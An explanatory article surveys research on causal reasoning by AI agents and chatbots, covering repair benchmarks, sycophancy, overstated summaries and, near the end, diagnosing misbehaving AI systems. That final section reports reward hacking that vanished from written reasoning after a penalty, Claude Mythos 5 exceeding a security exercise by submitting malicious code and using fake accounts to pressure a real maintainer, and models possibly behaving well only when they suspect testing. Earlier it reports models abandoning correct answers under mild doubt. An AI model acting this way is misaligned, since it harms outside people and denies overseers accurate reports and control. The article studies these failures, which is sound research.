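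2. Test the top three controls, turning each of them both up and down.
3. Search for the best dose of the one or two that worked best.

This script repaired 51% of the systems, and GPT-6 Astra repaired 53%. A procedure based on the PC algorithm repaired 46%, and random settings repaired 13%. On the full set of 540 tasks, the ranking script repaired 52.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 36.5%. The script never repaired a system from the last two rows of the table of structures, so it must have repaired about two thirds of the rest.

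The script does not account for confounders. It uses correlations to choose which controls to test, but not which way to turn them, so a correlation with the wrong sign should do little harm. This suggests that agents could easily guard against misleading correlations by testing each promising control in both directions, whichever direction the records favor. The paper did not test that instruction.

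The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The script keeps all its data in memory and refers to each control by an exact identifier, while an agent has to keep notes and describe its experiments in words. The script also doesn't adequately explain what went wrong, and a person deciding whether to trust the repair might want an explanation.

### When someone else poses the question

Agents do much better when they are told what to investigate. The easier questions in ACED-QUERY name the variables and ask, for example, whether one affects the other. An agent can request observational or interventional data before it answers "yes" or "no". Nine of 17 models scored at least 96% on these questions with their best agent design.

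In the harder questions, the agent has to find all the causes of a variable or make a decision under some constraint. One involves finding a change to a screening programme that detects more disorders early without producing more false alarms. An expanded set of tests raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves false alarms almost unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% of the harder questions right with its best agent design, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90%.

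Gemini recommended a working repair in only 2% of its runs, so its skill at answering causal questions did not carry over to repairs. The GPT-6 models led on repairs, but GPT-6 Astra got at most 77% of the harder questions right, and only 41% with the design that suited Gemini and Opus. ACED-QUERY's four-turn limit may partly explain these scores, since writing code uses up turns.

With the turn limit removed, about a third of the wrong answers came from agents that had already obtained strong evidence for the right one.

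A second, more controlled test comes from *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which asked agents to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given ready-made experimental results. It found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when each experiment had changed one variable and held the others fixed. It did so in 9 of 15 when the experiments had let the other variables respond, because an indirect cause then looks the same as a direct one.

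For someone who wants advice, that mistake is often harmless. If watering affects the harvest only through soil moisture, watering is still worth changing. The mistake matters when another change blocks the intermediate step, or when the person needs to know the size of the direct effect.

Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the errors in their main setting to the design of the experiments. This figure depends heavily on how they count, because they ignore anything an agent could have learned from observational data. When they included what a standard regression would have found in the data each agent had already bought, the share of errors due to inadequate evidence fell from 94.0% to 31.3%. In 65% of cases, the agent had enough data but drew no answer from it. Most of the errors came from a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

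In a separate comparison on 15 systems, GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes in every case and ran controlled experiments without being told to. These systems have no hidden variables, and the agent does not have to find a dose or combination that repairs anything. Astra's perfect score is therefore consistent with its record on ACED-REPAIR, where it usually tested the right lever in the right direction but then failed to find the right dose or combination.

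Instructions helped weaker models. Three models had never run an experiment that held the other variables fixed. Given a written five-step procedure, they averaged between 2.7 and 4.5 such experiments per task and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases.

### Memory and the number of experiments

In ACED-REPAIR, an agent sees only the result of its last action and the notes it wrote on the previous turn, though it can use code to look up older data. When Chen and colleagues showed agents the full history instead, some agents repaired many more systems.

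| Model | Repaired with notes only | Repaired with full history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 33% |

The gains for Astra, Opus and Qwen were statistically significant, and the changes for Sol and Haiku were not. With its full history, Astra also did clearly better than the ranking script. So some of what looks like poor causal reasoning in the main results is poor note-taking, or a lack of room to keep track of what happened.

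Opus also did better when allowed more experiments. It repaired 26% of the systems with a limit of 8 experiments, 39% with 15 and 48% with 30. Neither increase in repairs is statistically significant by itself, but its acceptance rate rose significantly, from 17% to 30%, when the limit rose from 15 to 30. Results also vary a good deal between runs. Sol's acceptance rate on the same 54 tasks was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs under identical conditions.

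### A trap set by the survivors

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the obvious reading of the data gives the wrong sign. An agent designs drones by deciding how strongly to protect each of seven parts. In the "Antenna Trap" scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. Bad weather destroys some drones' antennas, and those drones are more likely to come back.

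The agent can inspect damage only on the surviving drones, many of which have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna lowers the survival rate, even though it seems sensible, so the best design protects the antenna very little. The agent can discover this by sending out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches before it submits a final design.

None of the 30 models came close to the best possible results. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate, 68.0%, while the best designs reach 78% to 85% depending on the scenario. Removing the selection, so that agents no longer saw only survivors, raised the average across all models from 63.8% to 72.5%. Biased selection therefore misleads agents even though they can run experiments.

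The designs that agents tried show the sign error in more detail. In 12.5% of the 504 antenna sessions, the agent reduced the antenna's protection but stopped short of the best range. These agents changed the protection in the right direction but by the wrong amount, as happened in many of the failed runs in ACED-REPAIR. In another 9.7% of sessions, the agent reached the best range and then submitted a design with much stronger protection. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 found the right setting, and 70% of its drones survived, but it still doubled the protection in its final design.

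This looks worse than the 95% of ACED agents that kept a working repair, but the drone data are much noisier. An agent that uses all ten batches sends about 20 drones in each, while ACED's batches have 400 units. With only 20 drones, a design with a true survival rate of 70% will often show anything from 60% to 80%, so an agent can easily abandon a good design because of bad luck.

### Do experiments stop models from reversing arrows?

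In ACED-REPAIR and *CausalGame*, agents cannot set the outcome, so they have little opportunity to mistake it for a cause. In tests that ask for a whole causal graph, agents can reverse an arrow. An experiment should prevent this error, because if someone sets X and Y changes, X must be a cause of Y.

In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 small tables of noisy data from systems with four to seven variables. The models drew a causal graph either from those data alone or after a few interventions. The researchers tested the PC algorithm in the same way, adding a simple rule for choosing interventions. They scored the graphs' arrows by F1, counting a reversed arrow as wrong.

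| Method | Observational data only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 13.6 | 42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 |

Interventions tripled the algorithm's score but did not help the models. Random graphs scored 23.6, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. The models also drew too many arrows. With interventions, about 35% of Sonnet's arrows were right, compared with 67% of the algorithm's. Sonnet's rate was the same as that of the random graphs.

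Deb and colleagues do not report how many arrows ran backwards, but their scores allow a rough estimate. Sonnet scored 56.3 for linking the right variables when direction was ignored and 31.7 when it counted. This is consistent with Sonnet getting the direction right for little more than half of the links it found. Some of the other links may have had no direction rather than the wrong one, since models could leave an arrow undecided.

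*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. In this test, an agent studies an artificial crystal, changes some of its properties, and then predicts the resonance frequency of a second crystal that follows the same equations. On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of cases from observational data alone, but its F1 score for identifying the causal arrows between variables was only 0.47. When it could also intervene, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, while its F1 score rose to 0.80.

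An agent can predict the frequency accurately and still get the causal graph wrong, because prediction requires only the equation that links the frequency to the other properties. The agent can get that equation right without knowing which of those properties affect one another. Such an agent could recommend poor interventions even though its forecasts are excellent.

Noise probably explains why the two tests gave different results about the value of interventions. Except in special versions, *CausaLab* has no random variation, so an agent that changes one property can see exactly which others respond. Deb and colleagues gave their models only 10 to 25 noisy measurements per intervention and no way to run their own code. Those models may have understood what an intervention proves but been unable to tell a real change from a random one.

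In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can identify the direction and sign of every effect in a gene network. In these *ActiveSciBench* tasks, an agent raises or lowers the activity of genes to work out which ones activate or suppress which others. The researchers' best system recovered 31.1% of the 45 networks exactly. Missing an effect, reversing its direction or getting its sign wrong would each prevent an exact match, so this figure does not show which mistake was most common. The main model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and long out of date.

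Agents often stop before they have tested their conclusions. In *CausaLab*, agents used only about half of the permitted interventions in both successful and failed runs, and the failed runs typically ended with equations that contradicted data the agent had already collected. Yang and colleagues added a step that required the agent to check its conclusion against those data before answering. This raised the share of correct predictions from 48% to 60% on systems with four variables.

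## Giving causal advice to people

An agent can adjust a control and watch what happens, but a chatbot advising a person usually has only that person's description of the problem, which often includes a theory about the cause. The person also wants to know what to do, and may object if the chatbot questions the theory.

Suppose a manager notices that struggling teams hold nine meetings a week while other teams hold five, and asks whether to cut meetings so that the struggling teams can catch up. One possible reply accepts the manager's theory:

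> Yes. Nine meetings a week leave little time for focused work. Cancel the recurring ones, limit the rest to 30 minutes and keep two days a week free.

Another reply tests it:

> Possibly, but the trouble may be causing the meetings. Teams often meet more once a project starts to slip, and a hard project can cause both delays and meetings. Did the extra meetings begin before or after the first missed deadline? If you can't tell from the calendars, you could pick half of the struggling teams at random, cut their meetings, and compare them with the other half after two months.

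The first reply is good advice if meetings take up time that the teams need for their work. If delays lead teams to meet, the reply gets cause and effect backwards, and following it could remove something that helps them recover. If hard projects cause both the meetings and the delays, the manager has overlooked a confounder, and cutting meetings may change little.

The calendars can count against the manager's theory but not prove it, because a hard project may add meetings first and delay the team later. Choosing at random which teams cut meetings deals with that problem. Comparing them with the other teams also matters because teams that are doing unusually badly tend to improve anyway. If half of them would recover within two months whatever the manager did, cutting meetings for every team would seem to have helped that half.

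### When the user wants a recommendation

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four models on questions like the manager's. Each of the six scenarios described a correlation between the use of AI in organisations and some outcome, with evidence too weak to show causation. One version of the prompt invited academic scrutiny of the finding, and the other asked for practical advice. To count as cautious, a reply had to say that the evidence was insufficient, name a specific problem such as reverse causation, and suggest how to check.

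The models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, were cautious in 91.7% to 100% of academic replies but only 6.7% to 18.3% of practical ones. Of the 200 practical replies to prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or an explanation, only one was cautious. Nearly all the cautious practical replies therefore came from the remaining 40, so the kind of help a user requests seems to strongly affect how cautious the models are.

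Okumura then added one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." This raised the share of cautious replies to between 71.4% and 100%, so the models were evidently able to raise the objections they had left out. But the sentence points to the kind of fault to look for, and a manager who has not thought of reverse causation is unlikely to type it. The experiment also included no well-supported causal claims, so a model that replied cautiously to everything would have had a perfect score.

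How strongly the user seems to believe a claim also affects whether models challenge it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) phrased each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Models that reasoned before answering, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article.

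Those last figures partly measure how readily models follow instructions, since a model can write a one-sided article on request without being misled. More worryingly, when Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two open models had supported false claims, they found invented evidence in about 12%, almost always because the user had asked for a piece of writing. Most of the 13,000 claims were not chosen for being causal, so the study is better evidence about agreement with users than about causal direction.

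Challenging every assumption is not a solution. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking assumptions poorly makes answers to ordinary questions worse.

### Scoring acceptance and rejection separately

A test of causal advice therefore needs both valid and invalid claims. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) provides both in CausalT3, a set of 454 short cases that each describe a situation and make a causal claim about it. In one case, a hospital reports higher mortality among patients who took a certain drug, but doctors reserve that drug for the sickest patients, so the claim that it raises mortality is invalid.

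The simplest cases ask whether a described association is causal. In these cases, the models rejected nearly all the invalid claims but differed widely in how many valid ones they accepted.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% |

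Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims. In one case, someone struck a match, friction created heat and the sulfur ignited. Haiku rejected the claim that striking the match caused it to light, because oxygen and the absence of wind were also necessary. By that standard nothing has a cause, and an adviser who applied it could never recommend a change. The test included only 50 valid claims, so Haiku's true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%.

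### When the user pushes back

Chang tested how models respond to two kinds of user pressure, using 304 cases about interventions. In the first, the user argued that flawed reasoning was obviously sound and said that colleagues agreed. Most models almost never agreed with the user. In the second, after the model answered, the user said that the answer might be wrong and asked the model to think again, whether or not the answer was right.

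| Model | Right at first | Right at the end | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% | 5.4% |

The two Claude models switched away from about three quarters of their right answers, and their final accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing. Sonnet corrected all of its wrong answers, but it had only about ten. GPT-5.2 was much steadier, but it still switched away from about 34 right answers while correcting about 24 wrong ones, so a user who assumed that a changed answer was an improvement would have been wrong more often than right.

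According to the paper's list of findings, social pressure caused the reversals, but its results show that simple doubt caused most of them. The wording of the users' messages may explain the difference. The user who argued for the flawed reasoning also invited the model to say if it was a mistake, whereas the user who expressed doubt left the model only one other answer to give. In a real conversation, a model could stand by its answer and explain why.

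The models are also old. All but GPT-5.2, from late 2025, date from 2024 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 are several generations ahead. It is not certain which Claude model the figures describe, because *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor to the test, lists the same figures under the name Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When "it depends" is a good answer

CausalT3 also has 100 counterfactual cases, in which a model judges a claim to be valid, invalid or conditional on missing information. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92% of the time. It correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Chang calls this paralysis and suggests larger models may be more prone to it.

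Two of the paper's examples cast doubt on that diagnosis. In one, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. The claim is that the light would have stayed off if she had not pressed the button, and the correct answer is "conditional" because nobody knows how the light works. In the other, Bob presses a button and a machine beeps, and the paper counts GPT-5.2's "conditional" as a mistake. Nothing in the two stories explains why they need different answers. In a separate breakdown of errors, the paper also counts only 15% of GPT-5.2's answers as excessive hedging, which is hard to reconcile with the 92%.

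Checking whether a model tells the user what the answer depends on is more useful than counting how often it hedges. Geng and colleagues require a good refusal to identify the flaw in the reasoning, name the information that would resolve it, and decline to endorse the claim until that information is available. Saying "more research is needed" does not meet these requirements. If golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better but also train more, the missing information would be how the brand compares among equally skilled players. For the manager, it would be when the extra meetings began.

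In 1,000 cases from CausalT5k, five models recognised the flaw in the causal reasoning 77% to 91% of the time, but in 48% to 55% of all cases they recognised it and still gave an answer that did not reflect it. For example, a model might mention that struggling teams may meet more because they are struggling, and then recommend cutting the meetings.

That rate depends heavily on the choice of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to act on a flaw it had recognised in 55.2% of these cases, but it accepted only 1.5% of a different set of 1,360 tempting but unsupported claims from the same collection.

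### Checking an answer against its own reasons

Chang's remedy for such mismatches is a consistency check called Recursive Causal Audit. It works as follows:

1. The model gives an answer and its reasons.
2. A second language model, the judge, reads them without knowing the correct answer. It checks that nothing required is missing, that the reasons do not contradict each other and that the answer follows from them. If the user has applied pressure, it also checks that the answer does not rest on the user's opinion alone.
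3. If the answer fails, the model tries again with the judge's criticism in front of it. Its new instructions are to be sceptical, to ignore the user's hints, and to list the variables, causal links and assumptions.
4. After further failures, the model also has to say what evidence would change its answer. If no attempt passes, the system returns the one with the least serious faults.

A chart in the paper shows that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" less often with this check and scored better on both valid and invalid counterfactual claims. The paper gives exact figures only for a set of 500 mathematics problems with misleading hints. GPT-5.1 adopted the wrong hint in none of these problems with the consistency check, compared with 7.8% to 11.4% with other self-correction methods. However, it accepted only 88% of correct hints with the check, compared with all of them with the other methods.

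The check does not directly test causal direction. A model that wrongly decides that meetings delay teams will pass if it consistently recommends fewer meetings. Chang acknowledges that consistent but mistaken reasoning can pass. CausalT3 also provides little evidence of how often models reverse cause and effect, since only 6% of its cases involve reverse causation and the paper does not score them separately.

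### Overstated causes in headlines and summaries

Many people encounter causal claims in research summaries, and a model writing one can present a correlation as a cause. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked three models to write news headlines for 100 research abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between an internet meme and wind power in Fiji. GPT-4o mini wrote causal headlines for 35% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often, at a rate close to the 22% an earlier study found in press releases written by people.

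When the prompt implied that the finding was causal, all three models wrote more causal headlines, and GPT-4o mini's rate rose the most. The models are long out of date, and the topics are easy to joke about. A headline like "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" will mislead few readers, but the press releases described real research that readers might act on.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) tested the same three models on more serious material, health scenarios in which a treatment made no difference. For example, 40% of the patients who took a pill recovered, and so did 40% of those who did not. All three models tended to conclude that the treatment worked. They inferred a cause where there was no correlation, which is a different error from reversing causal direction or missing a confounder. The error may come from giving too much weight to the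 patients who took the pill and recovered, and too little to the rest.

Summaries can also drop the conditions under which a finding holds. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with human-written summaries of the same articles. The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries. If 20% of the human summaries had contained one, about 55% of the models' summaries would have. Turning "patients in this trial improved" into "the drug helps patients" is a different error from mistaking a correlation for a cause, but both make recommending a treatment seem better justified than the evidence allows.

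A model can pass on an exaggerated causal claim by accurately summarizing a study that makes one. According to *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025), 31% of 81,132 conclusions in abstracts of observational studies contain a causal claim. Some of those claims may be justified, since careful adjustment for confounders can support a causal conclusion.

### The expected sign of an economic policy

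Policy advice often depends on whether an effect is positive or negative, such as whether a higher minimum wage raises or lowers employment. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected 1,056 effects from 10,490 published findings in economics and finance. They chose effects for which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. Twenty models then predicted whether each effect was positive, negative, mixed or not significant.

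For 878 of these effects, the published result matched what one of the two sides expected. The models were right about 70.3% of the results that matched the interventionist view and 59.8% of those that matched the free-market view. Seventeen of the 20 models did better on the interventionist side. The gap was largest for health care, at 20.2 percentage points, and almost absent for trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the free-market side.

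Lee and colleagues interpret the gap as ideological bias. A gap of 9.5 points remained after they matched the two groups of findings by topic and difficulty. But the averages would also fit a forecaster with no politics that leaned towards the more common kind of result when unsure, and so did better on that kind. Of the 878 results, 57.7% matched the interventionist view, as did 59.5% of the models' predictions that took a side. Suppose such a forecaster predicted each kind of result as often as it occurs, got 59.8% of the free-market results right, and always erred by predicting the opposite side. It would then get about 71% of the interventionist results right, which is almost exactly the models' score.

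Matching the two groups afterwards does not rule this out, because the same expectation would affect the models' answers to the matched questions. Whatever the cause, someone who asks about a policy with a free-market result is more likely to get a wrong answer. These errors are only about whether there is an effect or what its sign is, since the question already states which variable is the policy and which is the outcome. The models' wrong answers also often had the opposite sign in the earlier study of intuitive and surprising policies.

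### Designing a study when no trial is possible

A government that has already changed a law everywhere cannot test it on a random half of the country, so an adviser has to find a fair comparison in existing records. One common method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time between two groups. Suppose one department cut its meetings in March and another did not. The change in the first department's delays minus the change in the second's estimates the effect of the cut, provided that delays in both would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

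Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *InterveneBench*, tested whether models can choose such methods for real policies. They collected 744 published studies and gave models the background of each policy without the study's design. To limit the role of memory, the main results use 74 studies published in 2025. GPT-5.1 scored highest of any single model, at 0.578 out of 1, but it scored only 49.3% for choosing the method the original researchers used.

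That score is worse than it sounds, because 42 of the 74 studies used difference-in-differences, so a program that always named that method would have been right for 57% of them. The comparison is rough because the scoring allows partial credit. However, more than one method can suit a policy, and a model loses marks for proposing a sound alternative. Shi and colleagues also divided the work among several agents that propose, simulate and criticise a design. This raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665, but its score for choosing a method rose only to 51.5%.

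InterveneBench does not test whether a model can calculate the effect. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes that step, testing seven leading models from choosing a method and variables to calculating the effect and interpreting the result. An earlier version of the test combined problems that experts had selected from published papers with artificial ones.

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether design errors lead to wrong advice. It contains 174 causal questions with real data, mostly from political science and textbooks. In the first version of the paper, a model named the right general strategy in 84% of cases but got every detail of the design right in only 30%, and news reports repeated those figures. In the current version, which tests GPT-5.3, the figures are 81% and 38%.

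The 38% figure understates the model's reliability. In 28 of the 108 designs with an error, the model used the wrong technical name for the quantity being estimated, but the strategy was otherwise recognisable. In another 24, it mistook an observational study for a randomised trial, but all 24 came from one collection of data on home visits to infants, so they probably reflect a single misunderstanding. More seriously, in 42 cases the model left out variables that the analysis had to adjust for. In a question about gender quotas and health spending, for example, it adjusted for nothing, while the reference design adjusted for five characteristics of each country.

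Despite these faults, 83.3% of the model's estimates fell within the margin of error of the reference result. The estimated and reference effects were both statistically significant but had opposite signs in only two of the 174 cases (1.15%). Much more often, in about a fifth of cases, only one of the two was significant.

Missed confounders were frequent here, but they rarely reversed the sign. The questions named the cause and the effect, so the model had no real opportunity to confuse the two. The manager's question also names a cause and an effect, but the manager may have them backwards.

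### Checks for users and advisers

The easiest precaution is to ask a neutral question. "Why might struggling teams hold more meetings?" gives the model less to agree with than "How should I cut meetings to help struggling teams?" Direct evidence comes from Sathyanathan and colleagues, who found that models supported false claims more often as the user's wording grew more certain.

Users can also ask the model to choose whether the meetings cause the trouble, the trouble causes the meetings, or something else causes both. In the closest test, Qwen models read odd stories and often denied a stated cause, but they picked the right direction almost every time when they had to choose between two. Those stories contained the answer, though, and the manager's data may not. Users may want to ask again with the options in a different order, because some models in the test on causal graphs may have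 favoured whichever came first.

Judging by Chang's results, asking "Are you sure?" is a poor check. Okumura's request to reconsider the causal relationships worked much better, perhaps because it gives the model something specific to examine without suggesting that the answer is wrong. But the two experiments used different models and cases, and nobody has tried Okumura's request on claims the model should accept, so it could also make a model doubt good advice.

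It also helps to ask what evidence would distinguish the explanations, because the user can check the answer without trusting the model's judgement. For example, the calendars might show the manager whether the meetings increased before the first missed deadline. Chang's audit includes a similar step after repeated failures, but the paper does not test that step separately.

Trying the change on a small scale is the strongest check in principle. Simulated repairs support this, since the simple script in ACED did about as well as the best agent by testing each promising control in both directions. None of these studies followed people who tested a chatbot's advice on a small scale. A small trial can mislead by chance. If the manager cuts meetings in 10 of 20 struggling teams, and each team has an even chance of recovering whether or not its meetings are cut, the two groups will differ by two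 or more recoveries about half the time. The manager would learn more by running the trial for longer, or by counting the days each team is late instead of counting recoveries.

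## Diagnosing other AI systems and choosing corrections

An engineer may ask a language model for advice on repairing another AI system. Companies run more AI agents than people can watch, so they use language models to help oversee the agents by checking and correcting their behaviour. The model detects bad behaviour, proposes a cause and suggests a correction. Causal direction matters when it proposes the cause, because the same records contain both the source of a problem and its symptoms.

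Suppose a coding agent repeats 12 commands in a typical failed run and three in a typical successful one. A helper might recommend a limit of five repeats. That would work if the repeats cause the failures, for instance by filling the agent's context window. If the agent repeats commands because something has already gone wrong, the limit would remove a sign of the trouble and perhaps the agent's way of recovering from it. In both cases, the engineer's charts would look better because they would show fewer repeats.

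AI systems already detect model misbehavior on a large scale. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. An earlier, smaller search by AI agents had missed a set of transcripts that contained one of the four incidents. Choosing a correction also requires knowing why the model misbehaved, which finding the transcript does not establish.

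### A penalty on written reasoning

In training, a model can get a high score through a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models often mention the shortcut in their written reasoning, so overseers can easily look for signs of it there.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

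| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that go with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who counted words about hacking would have wrongly concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

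This penalty was an accident, not a language model's recommendation, so it is not evidence that AI helpers confuse causes and effects. It does show what can happen when a correction targets a sign of the problem instead of its cause. In the simplest causal graph, a hack causes both a higher score and a remark in the reasoning. Penalising the remark leaves the hack and its reward in place.

In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably suppressed the words. But the comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at finding shortcuts. The real causal graph may also be less simple, because a model may need to write out a complicated hack to carry it out, in which case suppressing the writing would prevent some hacks. Dragan and Popa (2026),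 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Replaying an incident with different information

A better way to choose a correction is to change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this after an incident of its own.

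In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

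Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". That suggests an obvious diagnosis, that it attacked because it took them for simulated characters, and an obvious correction, which is to tell it that they are real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested the diagnosis in four steps:

1. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code and produced a summary of its work so far. Models use such summaries in long tasks, when the full record no longer fits.
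2. They made up to 16 edits to the summary, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet connection was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up the results of its actions, so it could not harm anyone.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

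After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample, so the obvious correction would have failed. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

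Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the explanation is largely "motivated reasoning", in which Mythos 5's drive to finish the task led it both to attack and to conclude that the target was simulated. In the terms used for the town and its clinic, this drive would be a confounder, and the belief about personas would be one of its effects. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue the task. As it got further into the task, the model also said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

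The one-sidedness of the invalid arguments is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and arguments for a true conclusion are less likely to be clearly invalid. The researchers also wanted to test the effect of the model's belief during the attack, but they controlled only the information in its summary. In one of the three attacks that followed the explicit ban, the model considered the contradictory statements in its summary and went ahead. The replay therefore shows that correct information was not enough to stop Mythos 5, but not that the model would have attacked a target it consistently treated as real.

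People chose the hypothesis and the edits here, so the replay is not a test of AI diagnosis either.

### Two models that never attacked, for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises to measure how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. In runs where a model didn't try, they read its reasoning to find out why.

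| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
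| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but apparently for different reasons, which a helper that looked only at the scores would miss. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so better tools might make it attack. These explanations come from the models' own reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behavior.

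Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5. Either better training or a greater ability to recognise tests could explain this. Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the later models suspected this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. If the later models attacked less because they recognised the test, repeating whatever produced Opus 5.5 could produce another model that behaves well when it suspects it is being watched.

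GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have behaved differently in an exercise with a real connection.

### How well AI systems find the source of a failure

Several tests ask AI systems to explain failures in other systems, though few of them involve misbehaving models.

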